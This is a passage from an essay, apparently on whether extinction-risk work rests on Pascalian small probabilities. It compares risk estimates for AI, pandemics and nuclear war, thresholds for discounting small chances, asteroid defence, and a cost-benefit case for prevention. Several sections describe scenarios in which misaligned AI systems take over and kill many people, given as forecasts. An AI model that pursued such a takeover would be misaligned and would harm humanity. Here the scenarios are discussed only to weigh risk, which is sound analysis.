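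The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland suspects that readers would give higher estimates of the risk if they were asked instead what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that safety requires five things, each with a 90% chance given the others. The chance that all five go right is 59%, so the risk is 41%. Someone could therefore get a lower or higher number by choosing whether to list the conditions for disaster or for safety. Doing it both ways is a useful check, and Carlsmith tried versions of his argument in both forms.

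In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he left for Anthropic in November 2025, he gave the technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying the entire future of the human species.

### Losing control and dying out

None of Carlsmith's steps requires anyone to die. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, even if billions of people go on living under AI rule. He mentions extinction as one way AI systems might disempower humanity, but also says they might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Deriving the chance of extinction from his figure therefore requires a further estimate of how likely disempowerment is to involve extinction.

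Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time, and that on average about half of the people alive would die. The systems might kill people to secure power, or build so much industry that the Earth became uninhabitable. But keeping humans alive through such an expansion would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for sparing us might be enough. A commenter thought this too hopeful and put the chance that the systems would care about us even a little at only 10–15%.

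Multiplying Carlsmith's original 5.1% by 25% gives about 1.3%. This combines two people's guesses about slightly different events, so the decimal place means little. But for someone who cares whether everybody dies, 1.3% is a better starting point than 5.1%.

### What people have estimated

Published probability estimates for the main dangers were produced in quite different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own judgements for the next hundred years. The website Metaculus pools forecasts from volunteers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and a 2022 survey asked machine-learning researchers about AI. Shulman and Thornley collect these estimates.

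In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting nearer events. Participants made forecasts, gave their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, gives the tournament's median forecasts for AI.

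| Danger | Event | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Thermonuclear war before 2070 | Metaculus | 11% |
| Nuclear war | Full-scale war within 100 years | Ord | 5% |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | At least 1 billion deaths before 2100 | 2008 conference | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | World population falls by a tenth or more within five years, before 2100 | Metaculus | 7.6% |
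| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | Extinction before 2100 | 2008 conference | 2% |
| AI | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | Tournament | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| AI | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | 10% |
| AI | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022 researchers | 5% |
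| AI | Extinction before 2100 | Tournament | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Any cause | Extinction before 2100 | Tournament | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |

The evidence is good for the early steps by which nuclear war could lead to extinction, but poor for the later ones. The weapons exist, and declassified records describe many accidents and false alarms. Luisa Rodriguez combined estimates from experts and superforecasters to get a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Martin Hellman put the annual risk from crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Over a century at a constant rate, Rodriguez's figure comes to about 32%, and Hellman's range to 2% to 39%.

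But Ord's two figures imply that only about one full-scale war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Rodriguez estimates that the famine after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer deaths, and some researchers doubt that the smoke would cool the climate so severely. Even 5.5 billion deaths would leave more than 2 billion people alive. Nuclear war is therefore one of the most likely ways for billions of people to die, but on Ord's numbers it is much less likely to kill everyone.

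For engineered pandemics, the drop from mass death to extinction is less steep, from 10% to 2% in the conference survey. This may be partly because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. The Metaculus figure is the product of two forecasts, a 33% chance that the population falls by a tenth and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did.

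In the tournament, months of argument did little to bring the experts and superforecasters together, and individual forecasts varied widely around each group's median. Seven people put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the other answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. It is hard to know which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, while many of the experts had chosen to study these dangers because they already found them alarming. Surveys of AI researchers are less affected by this selection, and a much larger one in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, again had a median of 5%. But answers to an earlier survey in the series changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

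The figures from 2026 are higher, but most come from people who work on the problem. In February, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and one attendee put extinction alone below 10%. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for views like these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

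Other estimates are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes an estimate of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

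In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, but he did not say that everyone would. He put the odds of a takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped the odds would be much better because companies would not build it that way.

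Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Multiplying the three-year figure by Redwood Research's 25% would give about a 4% chance of extinction, with some of the deaths coming long after the three years had passed. A reader who took "high risk of takeover" to mean that humanity will probably be extinct by 2029 would be greatly overestimating the risk.

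### Whether such numbers can guide action

Several people who give these estimates have little faith in them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Christiano said that there is no quantitative model and no reference class, so any number is a subjective opinion.

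The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can set premiums from the record of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record nor an accepted theory, so they have to rely on judgement. People can show that their judgement is good by making many accurate forecasts, but not about an event that nobody has seen. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 1% per century and another thinks it is 10%. If the risk is constant, a decade without extinction favours the first forecast by a ratio of about 1.01 to 1, which is very little evidence.

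In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to provide the missing record by collecting sets of past events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble. These comparisons suggested that AI control over the world was much more likely than extinction. But the choice of events was subjective, as Freitas Groff acknowledges, so the results still depend on guesswork about which events to include.

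This is a serious objection to any policy that depends on whether the risk is 3% or 10%, but it has less force where much lower figures would lead to the same decision. Shulman and Thornley point out that we often need to know only that a risk exceeds some low value, and they think it would be reckless to suppose that the chance of nuclear war this century is below 1%. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's first estimate, and still believes that it justifies major efforts. A government that does nothing about a danger because the probability is unknown is acting as though the probability were low.

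Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, stated the objection mathematically in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Most attempts to do good have fairly ordinary results, so a calculation that makes one of them look astonishingly good is probably wrong. How much to trust the calculation depends on how large its errors tend to be.

In a simple version, measure the value of a project in powers of ten, with a typical project at 0. Suppose that projects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about one in six is at least ten times as good as the typical one. If a calculation gives a value of *e*, and errors in such calculations have a standard deviation of *s*, the central estimate after allowing for both is

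*e* × 1 / (1 + *s*²)

Suppose the calculation puts a project at a million times better than typical, so *e* is 6. If the evidence is strong enough to keep errors fairly small (*s* = 1), the adjusted value is 3, or a thousand times better than typical. If the evidence is weaker and the errors are large (*s* = 3), the adjusted value is 0.6, or about four times better.

Karnofsky later explained that this does not rule out giving to a charity that works on existential risk. He thinks such a charity has to make a strong case that it will achieve something, and may not simply argue that even a tiny chance of success would be worth a lot. He also noted that people can misjudge more than the probability. Someone who compares a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives with a 50% chance of saving one may overrate the long shot, but may also underrate the ordinary rescue, since a person who is helped may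 go on to help others.

Chappell drew a different lesson in a comment on Lewis's essay about small probabilities. He proposed that a lack of solid evidence makes a probability Pascalian. His example was a series of ever larger elections, in which your chance of casting the decisive vote shrinks in proportion as the number of people affected grows. Chappell thinks voting never becomes silly, however small the chance, because we understand where the number comes from. The same would be true of a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction by tracking asteroids, if good statistical models supported it. A made-up probability, by contrast, could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Chappell concluded that a small probability is not Pascalian if it is either well grounded or not ridiculously tiny, so even a shaky estimate of 10% for AI would not count.

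Another commenter wondered whether people have evolved or learned to distrust ungrounded numbers as a defence against swindlers. The commenter had once planned to test this but never did.

Lewis agreed that grounding matters, and said that for cars or asteroids we have numbers we "can stand somewhat near", while estimating newer dangers requires extrapolating further from what we know. But Lewis wanted to account for weak grounding by lowering the estimate. On this view, someone who finds the whole story about AI outlandish may reasonably cut the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but should then take the result at face value and not discount it again for being speculative.

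The two proposals lead to different conclusions only when a probability is both tiny and poorly supported. If someone invents a one-in-a-billion chance, Chappell allows us to call it Pascalian, while Lewis would have us reduce it, perhaps to one in a trillion, and multiply as usual. For the dangers in the table, the conclusions are much the same. If we cut the 1% risk in the example of the 10,000 workers by a factor of a hundred, and assume that the benefit of their work shrinks in proportion, the average worker saves 8 lives in expectation instead of 800, which is still a good career.

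To stop Pascal's mugger, Lewis's method must also make the discount grow with the number of lives promised, as Karnofsky's model does. When only people now alive are at stake, the promise cannot exceed about 8 billion lives, so this problem does not arise.

Deciding how large the discount should be is harder. One forecaster calculated a 37.5% chance of doom from 11 claims about AI, thought it far too high, and reduced it to 3.38% to account for bias and other influences. A year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reported that the calculated figure had risen only to 42.22%, but the final estimate had risen fivefold. With the old discount, it would have been about 4%. Most of the change came from the forecaster's greater trust in the calculation, so anyone relying on a discounted estimate should find out the original figure.

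## How small a probability is too small to act on

A careful estimate of how much a project lowers the risk of extinction may still be very small after it is reduced to account for bias and thin evidence. Lewis cautiously set one in a million as the level at or above which nobody need worry about Pascal's mugging. A probability of 1 in 100 is clearly not Pascalian and 1 in 10 billion plausibly is, but people put a great deal of effort into reducing risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, and others usually regard this as prudent.

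Lewis was answering people who said things like "I only think this risk is 1/1000" and concluded that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. Other things being equal, work on a risk that is ten times smaller is ten times less valuable. That may be a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't make the work a Pascal's wager.

### Aircraft, elections and seat belts

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so Lewis puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Fewer than one in a million flights ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure, and the most recent such crashes Lewis could find happened in the 1990s. Airlines still buy aircraft that can fly on one engine, and they train pilots in simulators to handle an engine failure, though most pilots will never experience one.

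Voting fits the threshold less well. The estimate given earlier puts the chance of casting the decisive vote below one in a million whenever there are more than 10 million voters. A voter might expect only a few cents' worth of personal benefit from helping the better party to win, but the same benefit to everyone in a large country adds up to thousands of dollars. If every chance below one in a million were Pascalian, this argument could justify voting in a close Danish election but never in an American one. Lewis therefore treats one in a million only as a level above which there is no problem, leaves open what to do below it, and allows that a chance of 1 in 10^60 might call for different rules.

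Greaves and MacAskill point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet when cycling 35 miles or a seat belt when driving 500 miles, though the risk of death on either trip is only about one in a million. They think society can have a better chance than that of averting an existential catastrophe. They cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would give a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so.

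They are less confident about individuals. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 gift lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, and they doubt that any everyday decision depends on a chance that small. The closest example they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, and they suspect that people don't buckle up for that reason.

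### Asteroids

Lewis uses asteroids as an example in which the danger is extinction itself. An asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and Lewis estimates from the record of impacts that the chance of a "planet killer" is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per century.

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for near-Earth asteroids that might hit us. By 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90% of those at least 1 kilometre across. It had also tracked all those at least 10 kilometres across in 99% of the sky. Astronomers found none of the large ones on a collision course. The remaining chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million.

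Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much the survey reduced the risk of extinction. They assume that an impact of this size has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that if astronomers saw it coming, deflection, bunkers and food stores would cut that chance by a twentieth. The reduction is then at least 5 × 10^-16 per $100, or about 1 in 3 billion for the whole $71 million. The earlier figure of 1 in 300 billion for finding the remaining large asteroids comes from the same assumptions:

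1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1/300,000,000,000

So even here, only the frequency of impacts has been measured, and the other two factors are guesses. The survey also lowered the estimated danger far more than the actual danger, mainly because astronomers learned that the asteroids they found were going to miss us anyway.

Before the asteroid search, the risk was roughly at Lewis's threshold or somewhat under it, and the search reduced the chance of extinction by far less than one in a million. Lewis thinks most people are glad that somebody is looking. Perhaps they accept that a 1 in 3 billion chance can be worth $71 million, but they may also be thinking of smaller asteroids, which could kill a great many people but not everyone.

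Most of the work since then concerns these smaller asteroids. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) explains that Congress has set a goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across. Early in 2025, astronomers estimated that the newly discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Such estimates are fairly common for new discoveries, because astronomers need more observations to work out the orbit.

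Conventional telescopes rely on reflected sunlight and have trouble seeing dark asteroids, so NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to detect their heat. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a funding shortage delayed its projected launch from 2026 to 2028, while its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. By the second half of 2026, NASA was assembling and testing the telescope. Congress gave it $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a House bill would provide $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

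NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour. The impact cut 33 minutes from Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid, Didymos, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. The European Space Agency notes that earlier simulations had forecast a much smaller deflection. The impact also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, as Steven Chesley and colleagues report in *Planetary Defense* (2025), a collection of EPSC-DPS conference abstracts.

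ESA's Hera probe has reached the two asteroids and photographed the impact crater, and it will spend six months studying the pair. *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes the first findings, which the team presented on 25 November. Researchers still need the mass of Dimorphos to calculate how much momentum the collision transferred and how other asteroids would respond.

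According to ESA's *Space Safety Programme*, planetary defence can now deflect asteroids smaller than 1 kilometre with more than two years' warning. An asteroid 10 kilometres across with the same density as Dimorphos would have about 300,000 times its mass. DART and NEO Surveyor show that governments will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to guard against unlikely disasters, but they are therefore weaker evidence that governments would spend as much on a remote chance of extinction alone.

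### What the precautions cost

A Forum essay, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, objects to the comparison with seat belts. Putting one on requires so little sacrifice that it is like picking up a free lottery ticket from the ground, so we can learn little from it about how much anyone should give up for a one-in-a-million chance.

In the essay's example, $100 million could either save 100,000 people for certain or buy a one-in-a-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which would save 10^14 future lives. The sure benefit is a billionth the size of the possible one. Wearing a seat belt is therefore a fair comparison only if putting it on is about a billionth as bad as dying. The author thinks it is less bad than that, but distrusts intuitions about such small numbers.

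This distrust seems wise. Someone with fifty years left has about 1.6 billion seconds, so two seconds on a buckle uses roughly a billionth of their remaining life. In proportion to what is at stake, the two sacrifices are about equal, but 100,000 deaths are a far greater loss than two trivial seconds. Expected value depends only on the proportion, while many people who object to long shots also care about the absolute size of what they give up.

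Whether cyclists act on a small probability of death depends on how much they must give up to reduce it. They will wear a helmet for a 35-mile ride, which carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, but few cancel the ride, even though staying home would remove the whole risk. Riding with a helmet also maximizes expected value, as long as the ride matters more to them than avoiding that risk.

The everyday cases differ from extinction work in three other ways. First, their probabilities come from accident records. Second, a seat belt protects its wearer, and air passengers pay for their own safety through their fares, whereas a donor who chooses extinction work over bednets gives up a benefit that someone else would have received. Third, the everyday risks recur. A person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and with millions of flights a year, precautions against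 a one-in-a-million accident will almost certainly save somebody. Spaceguard shares at most the first of these features.

One Forum user thought that even a fairly large probability can feel Pascalian if the sacrifice is large enough. Pascal's wager may require people to give a significant share of their lives to a religion and force themselves to believe what they think is false. The user would feel averse to this even if the religion had a 1% chance of being true, had no rivals and offered no infinite rewards. They saw a similarity to people who devote their careers to reducing extinction risk, and so commit most of their altruistic effort to something they are very unlikely to change.

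By Lewis's standard, a 1% chance is ten thousand times too high to be Pascalian. The user's complaint is about the size of the sacrifice, which needs a separate test. Much of the unease about Pascal's wager comes from the sacrifice it involves, especially the self-deception, and most work to prevent extinction involves much less. A biologist who moves from cancer research to pandemic vaccines still earns a salary and doesn't have to deceive herself. Greaves and MacAskill concede that redirecting a career or a charity budget may involve some sacrifice, but they think it is far too small to give people an absolute right to refuse.

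People can also limit the sacrifice by putting only some of their resources into reducing small risks and keeping the rest for other work. The same Forum user suggested this for anyone who, like them, was unsure how much probability one may ignore over a lifetime. They thought the answer might even be more than 50%. The long-term future was not the largest part of their own giving.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

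Small-probability discounting goes back to a puzzle posed by the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the St. Petersburg game, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes *n* tosses you win $2^*n*. The expected prize is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite, although three times out of four you win $4 or less. In 1714 Bernoulli proposed that players should ignore the cases with a very small probability. If you ignore every case that needs more than 50 tosses, the game is worth $50.

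The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that maximising expected value can, with high probability, make a person's life go badly, and that a person has only one life. Suppose you can have $990 for certain, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 million and otherwise a loss of $10. The gamble is worth one cent more in expectation. Over a million such choices it would probably pay, but if you choose only once, you will almost certainly lose $10.

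Monton holds that discounting small probabilities is required, while Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) only that it is permitted. Smith thinks that any rule for a practical activity has to allow some margin of error. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 centimetres wide, a board that is 2 millimetres off may still be perfectly good, and he thinks decisions should have a similar tolerance. But a carpenter can explain why 2 millimetres do no harm, perhaps because the screws still fit. Smith needs a comparable reason why ignoring a small chance of a vast loss does no harm.

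Defenders of discounting have proposed very different thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton was willing to pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, and from that he calculated a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

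| Probability | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **Buffon's threshold** |
| 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe averted by $1 billion spent on AI safety (cautious estimate) |
| 1 in 144,768 | **Condorcet's threshold** |
| 1 in 1 million | Death while driving 500 miles; Lewis's level |
| 1 in 10 million | Extinction averted by one average career, in the example of 10,000 workers |
| 1 in 15 million to 1 in 150 million | Casting the decisive vote among 150 million voters |
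| 1 in 3 billion | Extinction averted by the Spaceguard Survey |
| 1 in 10 billion | Extinction averted by a $10,000 share of a $1 billion programme |
| 1 in 300 billion | Extinction averted by a $1.2 billion search for the remaining large asteroids |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | **Monton's threshold** |
| 1 in 33 quadrillion | Extinction averted by Shivani's $10,000 gift to asteroid detection |

Buffon would ignore every action in the table, including the billion-dollar AI programme, while Monton would ignore only the last action. The claim that extinction work depends on negligible probabilities therefore means little without a stated threshold.

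### Objections to discounting

Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and no others. Under Monton's threshold, if value has no upper limit, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize is still better than any given sure benefit. People who find a gamble at a slightly lower probability absurd are unlikely to accept this one.

Treating probabilities below a threshold as zero leads to bad choices, or gives no basis for choosing, when the options differ only below that threshold. Suppose a discounter who ignores chances below 1 in 100 million is offered one of two free missile launchers to stop an approaching asteroid. One has a 1-in-1-billion chance of working and the other a 1-in-2-billion chance. She should obviously take the first, but she has set both chances to zero and has no reason to prefer either. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision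 theory*, finds the same problem with causing harm. Below the threshold, a discounter is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between equal risks of a bad outcome and a far worse one. With a threshold of one in a million, a laboratory director could toss a coin to choose between a procedure with a 1-in-2-million chance of a fatal leak and one a thousand times safer.

The discounter can also choose a dominated option, one that is worse than another in some outcome and better in none. Suppose two missiles each have a 1-in-1-billion chance of stopping the asteroid, and only the first earns her a $1 billion reward if it succeeds. She is indifferent between them. She could add a rule against dominated options, but it would not help her choose between the launchers unless she also compared their chances of success. And if those chances matter when she chooses a launcher,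 it is hard to see why they stop mattering when she decides whether to fire.

Sometimes every outcome's probability is below the threshold. In a game based on one by Pruss (2022), a computer picks a whole number between −1 and 10 million at random, and you receive that many dollars. At worst you lose a dollar, and on average you win about $5 million. But each number has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of being picked, so someone who ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million would ignore them all.

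*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to repair the rule by grouping outcomes with similar prizes until each group is likely enough to count. This works for Pruss's game. The paper's author admits that the repair fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times the one before, but doubts that any theory gives a sensible answer there. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounters need a way to decide which improbable outcomes to keep, and that one kind of procedure for doing so leads back to fanatical verdicts.

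### Rounding down where the evidence runs out

Hayley Clatterbuck defends a more limited version in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She draws a distinction much like Chappell's, between well-grounded probabilities and guesses. She defends rounding down only for guesses and leaves open whether one may ignore known chances.

Her argument depends on how fine a distinction the evidence can support. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, evidence about a remote possibility may show only that its probability is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Expected value could then favour acting at one end of the range and doing nothing at the other, and the evidence would give no basis for choosing between them.

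This partly answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary, because the evidence determines where rounding may begin. Someone still has to decide how unclear the evidence must be. Clatterbuck also notes a possible flaw. If one of the hypotheses we take seriously always gives an event no chance, zero is always within the range and rounding down is always allowed.

She does not think people should always round down to zero when they are allowed to. Suppose that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Treating this as zero seems reckless to her, and one should lean towards the higher figure, because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing a chance to save everyone. Rounding down is more reasonable when some remote possibilities favour acting and others count against it. For example, the missile might have a 1-in-1-billion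 chance of success and a 1-in-5-billion chance of being seized by a terrorist who uses it to steer the asteroid towards us. If both figures are guesses, nobody can say with confidence which possibility matters more.

For asteroid searches, this version gives little reason to ignore even a 1 in 300 billion chance, since that chance is small mostly because of the measured frequency of impacts. For AI or engineered pandemics, the baseline estimates in the previous section are uncertain, but most are far too high to round to zero. Rounding down is more likely to apply to a single project's contribution, especially if the project could also make things worse.

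### Applying a threshold to a case

Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Anyone who dismisses it because that probability is too small needs a threshold higher than that, and would also have to dismiss the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. They could reply that the risk over a lifetime of driving is about 1 in 100, but then they have to let others combine the programme with similar ones. If the 1 in 100,000 figure was a guess, comparing it with a threshold doesn't make it more accurate.

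A probability threshold also ignores cost. If the threshold is one in a million, a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 is large enough to act on whether it costs $1 billion or $100 trillion. Spaceguard's reduction is below one in a million, so it would be too small to act on however little the survey cost.

Discounting small probabilities affects how far to go in funding work to prevent extinction once the best opportunities are fully funded. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^24 future people and assumes that $4,000 spent on bednets saves one life. Someone who maximises expected value should then prefer to bednets any use of the $4,000 that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10^24. The author would stop well before that. If the next project were a lone researcher whose work might lower the risk by 1 in 10^20, the author would treat the chance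 as zero and fund work that helps people now.

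## Counting the costs and benefits for people alive today

Cost-benefit analysis is another way to test the charge of fanaticism. Unlike a probability threshold, it considers what an action costs and how much good it might do. We count only people alive now, put a price on lowering their risk of death, and see whether the project is worth its cost. If it is, the case for it does not depend on the trillions of people who might live later.

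### The value of a statistical life

Governments already make this kind of calculation when they decide whether a safer road or a cleaner power station is worth the money. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the value of saving one life on average by slightly lowering many people's risk of death. It is based on what people would pay for these small reductions in risk, not on what they would pay to escape certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

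To estimate how much people value reducing their risk of death, economists ask them directly or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The jurist and economist Richard Posner applied the method to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued a life at $2 million to work out how much to spend on averting an asteroid strike, according to Walsh's *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids* (2017). Jason Matheny also drew on the value of life in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Both argued that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks.

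### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to the US government. They count the benefits of preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, so they include some disasters that billions would survive. They take three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

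If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion, at least five in nine people would die. Each American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which need not kill 5 billion people. However, Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill half of all people on average, which is close to 5 billion out of 9 billion. The assumption that the risk is constant may also be wrong, because the worst dangers from AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away. Shulman and Thornley think that better preparation in later decades would at least partly offset the greater danger.

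They propose a long list of measures. Those against pandemics include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network to monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. To reduce the nuclear risk, the United States could take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and keep AI out of nuclear command systems. It could also fund research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to give a total of less than $400 billion. Biological defences account for nearly $300 billion, and AI for at most $10 billion.

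| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that goes to Americans already alive | $517 billion |

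The benefit to living Americans alone exceeds the cost, even under mostly cautious assumptions. The $7 million figure is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the 7% discount rate is the highest that US agencies are told to use. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, they would be more than twenty times the cost.

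The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and say it is plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans cover the programme's cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. That is about a twenty-fourth of the risk they estimate for the decade. If the risk is ten times smaller than they estimate, the programme would have to remove about 40% of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

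The argument for preventing pandemics depends less on guesswork. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. Preventing a fifth of them would lower the risk to 0.8% and be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures cost less than that, so if they can prevent that many, they pay for themselves even if no pandemic ever threatens to kill everyone.

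The programme's total benefits could exceed its total costs even if some parts are not worth buying. The pathogen-monitoring network, for example, would cost about $122 billion over the decade, more than a third of the itemised total. A programme without it might provide nearly as much benefit.

Whether the spending is justified also depends on who pays. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at a fifth as much would gain about $26 billion from the same cut in risk, so it could not justify spending $400 billion alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them. The problem is worse for individuals, since someone who works on pandemic prevention bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Even a selfish American has reason to want the government to fund the programme, but little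 reason to work on it.

### How far longtermist reasoning would go

A common longtermist argument holds that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, so it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that a government guided by this premise would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk.

Suppose a measure would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion. If we count only people alive today, it saves 0.008 lives in expectation, worth about $114,000 at $14.2 million per life. If we also count Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 future people and give them equal weight, it saves a trillion lives in expectation, which would justify almost any price. When only present lives count, the amount worth paying shrinks with the probability, because the number of lives at stake cannot grow to make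 up for it.

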